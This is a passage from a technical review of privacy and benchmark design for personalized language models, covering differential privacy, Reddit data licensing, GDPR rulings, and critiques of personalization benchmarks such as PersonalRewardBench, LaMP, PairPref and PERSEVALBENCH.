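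Gated access keeps both the text and the identifier but limits who sees them. Zaman and Garimella recommend controlled environments for chat data, contracts that forbid re-identification and profiling, and repeated audits of what a model can infer. These controls slow research and may shut out students and small teams. They can also stop researchers from sending the text to a commercial model, which many evaluations with LLM judges require. However, they let the host remove a person's records later. PRISM's rule against identifying participants depends on everyone who downloads the file following it.

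### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces judgements about which details look risky with a mathematical limit on what a release can reveal about any one person. Let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it that turns a dataset into something publishable, such as a table or a trained model. It is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's records, and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

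$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the output would have been almost as likely if 0417 had never taken part, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, somebody who starts out 50% sure that she took part can become at most 73% sure after seeing the output. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the limit is 95%. The guarantee holds whatever else that person knows, including data published years later. It doesn't stop anyone from applying general findings to her. If a study shows that nurses like short answers, people can guess that she does too, whether or not she was in it.

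The loss of accuracy is easiest to see when a builder publishes individual choices. The simplest method flips some of them at random, so that each published choice is true with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. For a single choice and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is 73%. But the median PRISM participant made 19 judgements. If the same $\varepsilon$ has to cover all of them, each gets only $1/19$, and the published choices are right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. More sophisticated methods lose less accuracy. Protecting each judgement separately loses much less, but it gives someone who made a hundred judgements a far weaker guarantee than someone who made one.

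Developers can avoid some of this loss by publishing a trained model instead of the data. They can use differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the pooled model hardly depends on any one participant. A personalized model can't fully meet this condition, because the part that serves a particular user has to depend on that user's data. With reward factorization, a developer could publish the shared reward functions under differential privacy and estimate each user's weights on that user's own device. Other researchers would then have the model but no individual judgements for testing competing models.

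Free text is even harder to protect. Pham and colleagues note that differentially private rewriting tools offer provable privacy bounds but require a careful balance between privacy and usefulness.

### Synthetic replacements

Dataset builders can also publish simulated conversations instead of real ones. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* to avoid exposing real patients. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey and told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to play each person in a chat about mental health and to treat personal details as private.

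A second model could still recover 33–41% of each profile from the conversation, depending on how the team counted, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of the attributes it inferred. All but one of the 240 conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about the person's mental health. The conversations were fictional, but the profiles came from real respondents to a survey. The risk in this case is small because the survey is already public and anonymized. But if PRISM's conversations were replaced with ones generated from its participants' own profiles, the replacements would need the same protection as a simulator calibrated on real people.

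### Consent

The main ethical advantage of datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment is that participants can learn beforehand who will see their answers and decide not to take part. But they agree before they have typed anything, and few could predict what a model will be able to infer from their conversations in five years. WildChat offered visitors free use of a chatbot in return for permission to collect their conversations. Many of those who agreed were presumably thinking about the chatbot rather than the data collection. Reddit users wrote for other forum members, and nobody asked them whether their posts could be used as preference data.

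Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to what a model can infer about them in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their histories and rated 215 inferences drawn from them. Most were more curious than upset, and comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 felt uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some of these inferences were wrong, as when the system treated details from a pasted job advertisement as facts about the user. Others were right about something the user wanted to keep private. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising were the least welcome, with an average comfort of 1.74.

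Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the company that runs the chatbot, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside applications that act on the user's behalf. The sample was small, and people who dislike being profiled are unlikely to volunteer for such a study. Monteiro and colleagues didn't ask about university researchers or public downloads. But if comfort depends on the recipient, it is difficult to ask people to agree to open release, because anyone could receive their data.

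### The route from Reddit to AlignX

The comments in AlignX come from Reddit by way of three earlier collections. Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit, supplied them through its interface in April 2023, and the Allen Institute for AI included them in Dolma, its open collection of training text. Kumar and colleagues built ComPRed from part of Dolma, and Li, Guan and colleagues built AlignX from ComPRed. Li, Guan and colleagues base the legality of the original collection on a statement by the maintainers of the earlier datasets that it complied with Reddit's terms.

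Those terms changed in the same month, April 2023, when Reddit began to restrict its data interface (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The Decoder reported that the new terms forbade training a model on users' posts without the rights holders' permission. Pushshift soon lost its access. According to the blog post *On TheoryOfReddit*, one purported reason was that it kept data that users had deleted and was slow to act on their requests. Kumar and colleagues describe their source as the last licensed public Reddit dataset.

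Reddit has since made its conditions more explicit. In May 2024 it published its first policy on public content. Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024) reported that the policy requires businesses to pay for access and bars them from archiving deleted posts or building user identities for background checks. A third-party copy of Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* from 2026 bans training AI models on Reddit data without written approval, even for non-commercial work. A team that wanted to rebuild AlignX from current threads would therefore need Reddit's permission.

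Writers grant Reddit a licence to their posts by using the site. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* (2024), a filing with the state of California, records that the company had added an example of what this licence covers. The example probably concerned AI, since the clause that Dr_Jeff (2026) quotes in *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training* includes a right to train AI models on users' content. The licence allows Reddit to sell access to the posts, but it isn't informed consent to research, and it doesn't pass automatically to a university that finds the text in an archive.

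Li, Guan and colleagues release AlignX under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-SA 4.0). Others may copy and adapt it for non-commercial purposes if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. But the researchers can license only the rights they hold, and they didn't write the Reddit comments in the dataset. A copyright licence also doesn't settle privacy claims. It is unclear whether Reddit's later rules bind someone who downloads AlignX from another site and never agreed to them.

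Privacy protection is weakest when people want their comments deleted. Kumar and colleagues left out comments that users had deleted or edited, but they could only check the snapshot. A comment deleted in 2024 may still be in Dolma, ComPRed, AlignX and every private copy. Removing usernames makes deletion requests harder to honour, because the maintainers can no longer look up a person's comments. The person would have to find each comment by its wording, then prove they wrote it. Keeping identifiers exposes people more but makes it easier for maintainers to honour their requests, at least until others have downloaded the dataset.

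### Pseudonymous data in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person. Under recital 26, pseudonymous data count as personal if additional information could tie them to a person, while anonymous data fall outside the law. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether to consider the means available to anyone or only those available to the organization that holds the data.

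The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a dispute over pseudonymized data on 4 September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB* (case C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key linking codes to names. The commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

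The Court held that whether pseudonymous data are personal can depend on who holds them. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which could link the codes to names. For a recipient, their status depends on whether it can realistically identify the people concerned. The Court also held that the Board's duty to tell people who would receive their data had to be judged from the Board's position when it collected the comments, so the Board couldn't avoid that duty by arguing that the comments were anonymous to Deloitte. The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

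In the judgment, the Court also treated a personal opinion as necessarily relating to the person who holds it, because it expresses that person's thinking. Choosing one response over another expresses an opinion too, so a linked record of such choices very probably relates to the annotator. This leaves open whether anyone can identify the annotator.

For a research team that keeps the key, the records are personal data, and the GDPR applies in full if the team is within its scope. Someone who downloads the file may be in a different position, but the experiments with agents weaken the argument that identification from free text is unlikely. Open release makes that argument even harder to sustain, because the publisher can't know what means of identification the recipients have. In a 2023 ruling on vehicle identification numbers, the Court had already found that data can be personal for an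 organization that passes them to someone able to identify the people behind them. Linked choices on assigned prompts, with no profile and no text by the annotator, are much easier to defend as anonymous than linked conversations.

The GDPR offers more protection against inferred data than Zaman and Garimella suggest when they write, citing earlier legal scholarship, that laws like it offer virtually none. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that information from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation receives the special protection for sensitive data, even if it never mentions the subject. The same reasoning could cover conversations that indirectly reveal religion or health. But people can't easily use this protection when they don't know what others have inferred about them.

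### Why companies keep their feedback

Chatbot companies have the records that personalization research lacks, including ratings and choices by the same account over months or years. They rarely publish these records in linked form, probably because of both risk and self-interest. Once a file is public, a company can delete a customer's data from its own servers but not from copies others have made. It also can't promise that histories labeled with codes instead of names will stay anonymous as models improve. AOL withdrew its search logs within days of releasing them, and Netflix cancelled a second public contest in 2010 after a privacy lawsuit.

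The data are also commercially valuable. Pham and colleagues call conversations with language models a "strategic gold mine" for the companies that hold them, which use them to train models, study customers and sell advertising. Publishing linked feedback would give competitors the same material for free. Privacy is a real obstacle to release, but it also gives companies a justification for withholding data that they have a commercial interest in keeping.

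A company could run outside researchers' methods on its own records and return only the scores, not the conversations. Researchers could then test a personalized model on far longer histories than PRISM contains, but they would have to trust the company's account of who the users were, how it selected them and what counted as a preference.

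## Designing a benchmark for personalization

Anyone who turns a preference dataset into a benchmark must decide which conversations to hide from the models, how much of each user's past to show them, and what to count as a right answer. Each decision can raise or lower a model's score without any change in the model. Xie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field had no universally acknowledged benchmark. The field now has many benchmarks, and a method that does well on one can lose to a simple baseline on another.

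### Which users and prompts to hold out

A benchmark can test a model on new people, or on new material from people in its training data. LaMP, a widely used benchmark built from text such as headlines, product reviews and tweets, has a data split for each. *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) uses the split by user, because its method has to work for new users. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) uses the split by time, in which a model may draw only on documents the user wrote earlier.

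New users drawn at random will still resemble the training users, so *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) adds a second test set of the users least like those in training. Choosing users with long histories can also make a test easier. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) runs a supplementary test on the users with the longest histories. For the abstract-writing task, these are 101 people with an average of 1,291 past records each. Their results show what personalization can do with far more data than most users have.

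Answers to held-out prompts can leak into a participant's history in two ways. Suppose a PRISM participant gives four opening responses scores of 90, 70, 40 and 20, which makes six preference pairs. A builder who assigns pairs at random may put "first over second" and "second over third" into the history and "first over third" into the test. The model can then infer the test answer from the two history pairs. Later turns can also leak answers, because PRISM's conversations continue from the highest-scoring response, so the text of the second turn contains the winner of the first. A builder can prevent both leaks by keeping each conversation whole and using only earlier conversations as history.

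Even separate conversations may be too alike. For example, a user might ask about bread four times and always choose the recipe that gives weights in grams. If three of these conversations are in her history and the fourth is in the test, a model can succeed by finding the most similar earlier question and choosing the same kind of answer. This is useful in a product, but it doesn't show that the model can predict what she would want from an answer about tax. To test that, the builder has to hold out whole topics and report accuracy on them separately.

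When several users judge the same pair of responses, a random split can leak information about that pair from the training set into the test set. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* has 50 simulated users judge each pair of responses to PRISM's prompts. Under a random 80/20 split, the training set would contain about 40 of the judgments on each pair, and a model could predict the other ten from which response was more popular. The paper avoids this by splitting both the users and the pairs into training and test sets.

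### How much history to show

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well methods adapt to a new user after 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs. PRISM collected judgements from real people, and its median participant made only 19. A method's result at 300 pairs doesn't show how well it would work with 19.

More user history doesn't always help, because the model has to find the relevant part. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that even capable models become much worse at following preferences as conversations grow longer and as users express them less directly. A benchmark with a single history length can favour a method that happens to suit that length. Reporting accuracy at several lengths is more informative, and including zero shows how many answers the model gets right without knowing anything about the user.

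### The pooled model and the wrong profile

A personalized model can beat an untrained one for reasons that have nothing to do with individual users. During training it learns what people in the dataset generally like, how long their favourite responses are, and which topics they care about. A pooled model trained on the same pairs learns this too, so only the personalized model's lead over the pooled model can be attributed to personalization. The comparison is only fair if both models start from the same base model and are trained with the same method and amount of compute.

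The second comparison replaces the user's history with another user's. If accuracy stays the same, the personalized model isn't using the user-specific information in the history. If accuracy falls, the model is responding to the history, but this alone doesn't show that personalization helps. For example, if the model scores 65% with the right history and 55% with the wrong one, but a pooled model that uses no history also scores 65%, then the personalized model has learned to use the history, but the pooled model would serve its users equally well.

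Neither comparison is standard. Many papers report an untrained model as the main baseline, as Li, Guan and colleagues did for AlignX. LaMP studies more often include a shared model. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* trains one for each task without user context. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* shows how much each step adds by comparing the pretrained model, a shared adaptation to the task, retrieval from the user's history, and private parameters for each user.

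### Four designs

| Design | What the model receives | What it produces | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a real user's choice (PersonalRewardBench) | A user's past choices, a new prompt and two responses | A ranking of the two responses | Pairwise accuracy |
| Reproducing what a user wrote (LaMP) | The user's past texts or ratings and a new item | A label, a rating or a short text | Accuracy, rating error, or word overlap with the user's text |
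| Following stated preferences (PrefEval, PersonaMem) | A long conversation in which the user reveals preferences, then a question | An answer, written or chosen from a list | Share of answers that respect the preference |
| Meeting a personal rubric (Personalized RewardBench) | A question and two responses, with or without the user's history | A ranking of the two responses | Pairwise accuracy, where the right response is the one that meets the rubric |

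Only the first design measures whether a model can predict which response a real person preferred. The others replace the person's judgement with something easier to obtain.

### Predicting choices: PersonalRewardBench

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) introduces PersonalRewardBench, which is built from PRISM and Chatbot Arena votes using three filters. The first removes users with fewer than five preference pairs. In the second, GPT-4o-mini rates how much room each prompt leaves for personalization. The third keeps only pairs on which five LLM judges disagree strongly. After filtering, 131 of the 13,383 Chatbot Arena users remain, with a median of 7 pairs each, and 723 of the 1,500 PRISM participants remain, with a median of 22.

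The filters focus the test on pairs where taste might matter, but they also lower baseline scores. If five general-purpose judges disagree about a pair, the pair will be hard for another such judge too. A prompted model without user information will score close to 50% partly because of how the builders chose the pairs.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, compared many methods on this benchmark. Their own method, P-GenRM, reads a user's history and any stated preferences, writes a description of what the user wants from the current answer, turns it into weighted criteria, and scores each response against them. These are the accuracies for models based on Llama 3.1 8B:

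| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Prompted judge with preference history | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry reward model, fine-tuned | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| GPO (personalized) | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| VPL (personalized) | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL (personalized) | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| SynthesizeMe with a fine-tuned reward model (personalized) | 69.8% | 62.8% |
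| P-GenRM (personalized) | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 scorings (personalized) | 75.9% | 68.1% |

GPO trains an extra module to predict a user's choices from a few examples, VPL compresses past choices into a hidden summary, and PAL treats each user as a mixture of typical tastes. All three beat the judge without user information but trail the pooled model by 5 to 10 points, so a paper that reported only the first baseline could present them as successes. SynthesizeMe, which infers a persona from past choices, is ahead of the pooled model on Chatbot Arena and slightly behind it on PRISM, but both differences are within the reported margins of error.

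P-GenRM's advantage also depends on the baseline. It leads the prompted judge by 16 points on Chatbot Arena and 13 points on PRISM, but it leads the pooled model by only 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 points on PRISM. With the 70B version of Llama, the lead over the pooled model on Chatbot Arena shrinks to 2.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 on each figure.

Even these smaller differences don't isolate the effect of personalization. The pooled model outputs only a number, while P-GenRM was trained to write out its reasoning using examples from OpenAI's o3, then trained further with reinforcement learning. The pooled model, however, was trained on the unfiltered data, which may have given it more examples. A closer control would be P-GenRM trained the same way without user histories. Averaging 24 scorings raises P-GenRM's accuracy further, but averaging can make any noisy judge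 more accurate, so the pooled control would also need to average 24 scorings.

One result in the paper comes close to the wrong-profile test. When P-GenRM scored responses using only the histories of eight similar users, its accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, below the pooled model on both. The model's scores therefore depend on whose history it is given. The drop is stronger evidence of this because the eight users were the closest available matches rather than users chosen at random.

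An average score can also hide which users benefit from personalization. Zhang, Lin and colleagues sorted PRISM's users into groups with similar inferred tastes and found that P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58% in one group to 75% in another.

### Reproducing what a user wrote: LaMP

LaMP avoids the shortage of preference judgements by using texts and labels that people had already produced for other purposes. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) uses LaMP's six public tasks. In three, the model identifies which paper a researcher would cite, chooses a tag for a film, or predicts a user's product rating from 1 to 5. In the other three, it writes a news headline, a title for a scholarly paper, or a tweet in the user's style. A seventh task uses private emails, so many teams leave it out.

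For the writing tasks, the usual metric is ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that the model's text shares with the user's own. If a journalist wrote "Council delays bridge repairs again" and a model proposes "Bridge repairs postponed once more", the headlines share only two of their five words, though the journalist might like the second just as well. ROUGE also gives credit for words that any competent writer would take from the article, and a shared model trained on everyone's headlines will learn to use them too.

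A more basic problem with LaMP, AlignX and PAPI is that people don't necessarily want to read what they would write. LaMP is a good test of a tool that drafts text in the user's name, but a weak test of a model that answers the user's questions.

Results from different LaMP papers also may not be directly comparable. The organizers withhold the test answers, so *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* reports results on the validation set, which developers normally use to choose settings. A team that tries many settings and reports the best validation score will overstate its accuracy. Task names also vary between papers. LaMP-2 is film tagging in *Beyond Isolated Behaviors*, but in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) it is sorting news articles into 15 categories.

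The latter paper is a good model for splitting the data. It uses 40 users for training, 30 for choosing settings and 200 for testing, with no overlap, and it keeps each test user's test item out of that user's profile. The method it examines didn't carry over from one group of users to another.

### Following stated preferences: PrefEval and PersonaMem

In the third design, the builder writes a preference into the conversation and so knows what a correct answer must respect. For example, a user might mention early on that they don't fly, then ask where to go on holiday after a long exchange about other matters. A good answer suggests places they can reach by train, even though they haven't repeated the preference.

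*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark of 3,000 pairs, each combining a user preference with a question, across 20 topics and in contexts of up to 100,000 tokens. Some preferences are stated explicitly, while others are only implied by the user's choice between options or by a longer dialogue. The models tested often failed to apply a preference in a long conversation without a reminder, though fine-tuning on PrefEval improved their performance.

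Preferences in PersonaMem change, unlike those in PrefEval. The benchmark, presented in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), has more than 180 simulated histories for 20 personas and about 6,000 questions of seven types. Some questions test whether the model remembers a fact, and others test whether it notices that a preference has changed and adapts its advice. According to *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), even the best models of the time struggled with these long histories and changing preferences.

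Six thousand questions sounds like a large test, but those about the same persona aren't independent. If each persona has $m$ questions and the results for one persona have a correlation of $\rho$, the questions carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 300 questions for each persona and a modest correlation of 0.05, PersonaMem's 6,000 questions would be worth about 375. The correlation here is only an assumption, but the formula shows why adding users usually improves a personalization benchmark more than adding questions about the same users.

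*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) starts from more than a million recorded social media actions by 200 users, over 4,000 per user in 30 days, and infers preferences from repeated evidence. Although the actions are real, the pipeline constructs the preferences and the conversations based on them, much as in AlignX.

These benchmarks test whether a model remembers and follows a known preference, but not whether it can learn an unstated one from a user's choices between responses. PRISM's records make it possible to test that. The benchmarks also need a run without the user's history, because a model may satisfy a common preference by chance. For example, many generic recipes for a quick soup would suit a vegetarian.

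### Meeting a rubric: Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from LaMP-QA, a dataset in which each question comes with the asker's earlier questions and a list of points that a good answer for that person should cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one that covered the points and one that avoided them. The first counts as preferred, but the askers themselves didn't choose between the two.

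The preferred and rejected answers were meant to be equally good in general and to differ only in how well they suit the user. Annotators' ratings only partly confirm that they do. On a scale from 1 to 5, the preferred answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for meeting the rubric in the three subject areas, and the rejected ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49. But the preferred answers also scored higher for general quality. In society and culture, their helpfulness averaged 4.97, against 4.30 for the rejected answers. The paper's claim that the answers differ "exclusively" in personal alignment is therefore too strong.

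The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, does not exceed 75.94% accuracy in any area, which Ma and colleagues take as evidence that reward models struggle with personalization. But in the main test, the general-purpose models received no information about the user, so they could not personalize. Their accuracy measures how often the preferred answer can be guessed from the question alone. Ma and colleagues attribute this accuracy to an overlap between what the rubrics require and what most people like. A simple classifier given only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" reached 61% to 65%, which suggests that some preferred answers can also be identified by their style.

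When Gemini 3 Flash received the true rubric, it reached 98% to 99%. Ma and colleagues interpret the gap of more than 20 points as the part that depends on personal preferences. However, the same model had written the answers from the same rubrics, so a near-perfect score is unsurprising. It is more useful to measure how much of the gap a model can close with the user's history. Adding the history to the prompt made general reward models less accurate, but using a separate model to first convert the history into a predicted rubric restored their accuracy and often raised it above its original level.

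For fine-tuned models, the benefit of a profile depended on the base model. With Llama 3.1 8B, profiles helped in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject area. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model reached 71.2% on lifestyle questions without a profile and 68.6% with one. According to an appendix, however, the Bradley-Terry model "without" a profile still received some user context, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the profile's effect. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't measure whether a model serves the same person well on different occasions.

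### Does a higher score lead to better answers?

Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models that score higher on their benchmark also lead to better answers. They used each of six general-purpose reward models in two ways. In best-of-N selection, a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, they used the reward model's scores to train the small model. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, then judged the answers against the user's rubric.

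The agreement between two rankings of $n$ models can be expressed as Spearman's correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. The accuracies below are averages over the three subject areas, calculated from the published figures.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Rank on benchmark | Rank in best-of-N | Rank after PPO |
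|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 26 for best-of-N and 22 for PPO, which gives correlations of 0.26 and 0.37. The new benchmark therefore did better than the two parts of PersonalRewardBench, which reached between 0.03 and 0.14, but a random ordering of six models would reach at least 0.26 about one time in three and at least 0.37 about one time in four. The benchmark did identify the best model, which accounts for its high scores on measures that give extra weight to the top of the list, but it ranked last a model that came second in both practical tests. Ma and colleagues call benchmark accuracy a "faithful predictor" of practical results and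 argue that their rankings are robust because each accuracy comes from about a thousand pairs. More pairs make each model's accuracy more certain, but the correlations are still computed from only six models.

The PPO results are also unstable. Ma and colleagues trained without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With InternLM2 20B as the reward model, the average rubric score on arts questions fell from 0.12 before training to 0.007 after. The PPO ranking may therefore reflect how robust the reward models are to optimization without this penalty more than how well they judge personal taste.

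Neither users nor annotators judged these outcomes. The judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's own pairs, but those pairs are easier to tell apart than 16 attempts by the same small model, because one answer covers the rubric and the other avoids it. The six reward models were also general models that scored answers without seeing a profile, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benchmark can identify the best personalized reward model.

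### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods under the same conditions and found that the conclusion depends strongly on the choice of dataset. They used P-Soups, with six artificial users designed to disagree; PersonalLLM, with eight simulated users; and TL;DR, with the five real annotators who had judged the most pairs of summaries.

| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% of users oppose the majority | Each user's agreement with the majority |
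|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | 100% | 98% | 51% to 59% |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 16% | 33% to 93% |
| TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 81% to 87% |

On TL;DR, nearly all the methods performed about equally well, since a model that follows the majority already predicts most of each annotator's choices correctly. Where users strongly disagreed, the gap between methods reached 36%. Li and colleagues' method, which combines shared parameters with a small set of parameters for each user, was the most accurate. It beat the strong baseline of training a separate reward model for each user by up to 6%. Retrieving three of a user's past choices and adding them to the prompt barely beat random guessing, perhaps because the 7B model was too weak to learn from them.

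Dong and colleagues define the room for personalization as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the highest accuracy possible given users' own inconsistency. A benchmark can't distinguish good methods from bad ones when this gap is small. In benchmarks such as P-Soups, the gap is so large that the gains methods show there won't carry over to populations whose members agree more.

The average also obscured the results for one user who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted this user's preferences poorly, a separate reward model predicted them well, and Li and colleagues' method fell in between. A benchmark that reports only mean accuracy would rank Li and colleagues' method above separate models without showing that it is less accurate for this user.

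With only 30 to 300 pairs from a new simulated user on PersonalLLM, GPO came close to the accuracy of reward models trained on a user's complete data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user barely improved on the pooled model. In the results reported for P-GenRM, however, GPO scored 6 to 9 points below the pooled model on PersonalRewardBench. The main difference is that PersonalRewardBench's users were real people, though they also had fewer pairs each and the base models differed. A ranking of methods on simulated users is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on PRISM.

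Dong and colleagues also checked whether fitting a reward model to individual users harms its other abilities. They fine-tuned a model that already performed well on safety and reasoning, then tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark in which a model has to pick the better of two responses. Its accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%, a loss they call a "personalization tax". The losses occurred after training on the two artificial datasets, while performance remained largely stable after training on TL;DR's real annotators. A reward model that ranks responses less accurately could lead to unsafe answers if a developer trained a chatbot on its scores, but the study didn't test this. Attributing a loss to personalization also requires ruling out that fine-tuning a pooled model on the same pairs would cause it. All these models would appear improved on a benchmark that measured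 only preference accuracy.

### When a preference should not apply

Most benchmarks reward a model for using what it knows about the user, so a model that brings up a preference at every opportunity can score well. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can also leave a preference aside. Each of its 1,227 test cases keeps the preference and the request the same but changes the situation. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market, first with enough credit for it and then with only enough for coffee from the self-serve urn.

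Models face each case in two forms. They choose between four given replies, or they write their own answer, which DeepSeek V4 Flash then judges. Success requires an appropriate answer in both situations, so a model that always or never uses the preference fails every case. These are the results for four of the eight models:

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers | Wrote suitable answers in both situations |
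|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply from the list both times. When it wrote its own answer for the second situation, it advised the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. A multiple-choice benchmark would have missed this failure, because its list of replies shows the model that it could set the preference aside.

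Lu and colleagues ran controls that other benchmarks lack. Without the description of the situation, the models they tested chose the preference about equally often in both cases. Without the stored preference, the models' written answers scored only 7 to 16 out of 100 for matching it, compared with 65 to 88 when they had it. The answers therefore follow the preference because the models were given it, not because most people share it.

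The very low success rates for written answers may somewhat exaggerate the problem. A chosen reply can acknowledge the preference and still count as suitable if it then departs from it, but a written answer must not rely on the preference at all, and the judge might treat a polite mention as reliance. Lu and colleagues also exclude answers that offer one option with the preference and one without, although some users would welcome the choice. A stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 17.9% to 26.8%, but the model still used the preference in both answers in 54% of cases.

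### Testing the judges

PairPref, like most benchmarks with written answers, needs a judge that can tell whether a response uses personal information properly. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 403 scenarios in which something the user said earlier should still apply, should carry over to a related task, or should no longer matter. Each scenario has one right response and one with a deliberate error. The judge reads the conversation and a single response, then decides whether it is right, underuses the user's information or overuses it. Some errors involve both underuse and overuse, such as following an outdated preference instead of the current one, and for these either verdict counts as correct.

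Two people judged the responses in 100 of the scenarios under the same conditions as the models:

| Judge | Underuse recognized | Overuse recognized | All errors recognized | Right responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 68.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.0% | 1.0% |
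| Average of two people | 94.4% | 56.3% | 76.0% | 5.5% |

People were far better than the models at noticing that a response had ignored something relevant, but no better than some of them at noticing overuse. This suggests that how much personalization is too much is partly a matter of opinion. The published results omit a fifth judge, Claude Opus 4.6, because of release restrictions. Several of these models also have newer versions now.

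The study also shows why a judge's rate of recognized errors needs to be compared with a baseline and reported with its rate of false alarms. On the full set of scenarios, a judge that always answered "overuse" would recognize 67.7% of the errors, slightly more than the best published model (66.5%), but it would also wrongly flag every correct response.

The models often mistook an error for its opposite. They classified 26.6% of the responses that ignored a preference as having used one they shouldn't have. A developer who relied on this feedback would make the model less personalized when it needed to be more so. Highlighting the relevant lines of the conversation raised recognition only slightly, so finding the evidence wasn't the main difficulty.

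Liu and colleagues found that the judge picked the right response in 89% of cases when it saw the right and wrong responses side by side. When it scored each response separately, it picked the right one in 63% of cases, and more than a third of the pairs ended in ties. Benchmark builders can therefore get more reliable verdicts from direct comparisons. But a comparison only shows which response is better, so it doesn't reveal when both models bring up the user's coffee habits where they don't belong.

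## How much individual taste the labels can reveal

Dong and colleagues measured how much personalization could improve accuracy before reaching the limit set by users' own inconsistency. Nobody knows that limit for most preference datasets. A reward model that scores 65% on PRISM may therefore still have much to learn about the participants' tastes, or it may have learned nearly everything and fail only on choices that the participants wouldn't repeat.

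### The noise ceiling

Suppose that Maria prefers short answers but sometimes misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. Let $q$ be the probability that her recorded choice matches her stable preference. If she judges the same pair at two sittings, both choices match her preference with probability $q^2$, and both miss it with probability $(1-q)^2$. Her choices agree in either case, so the share of pairs on which they agree is

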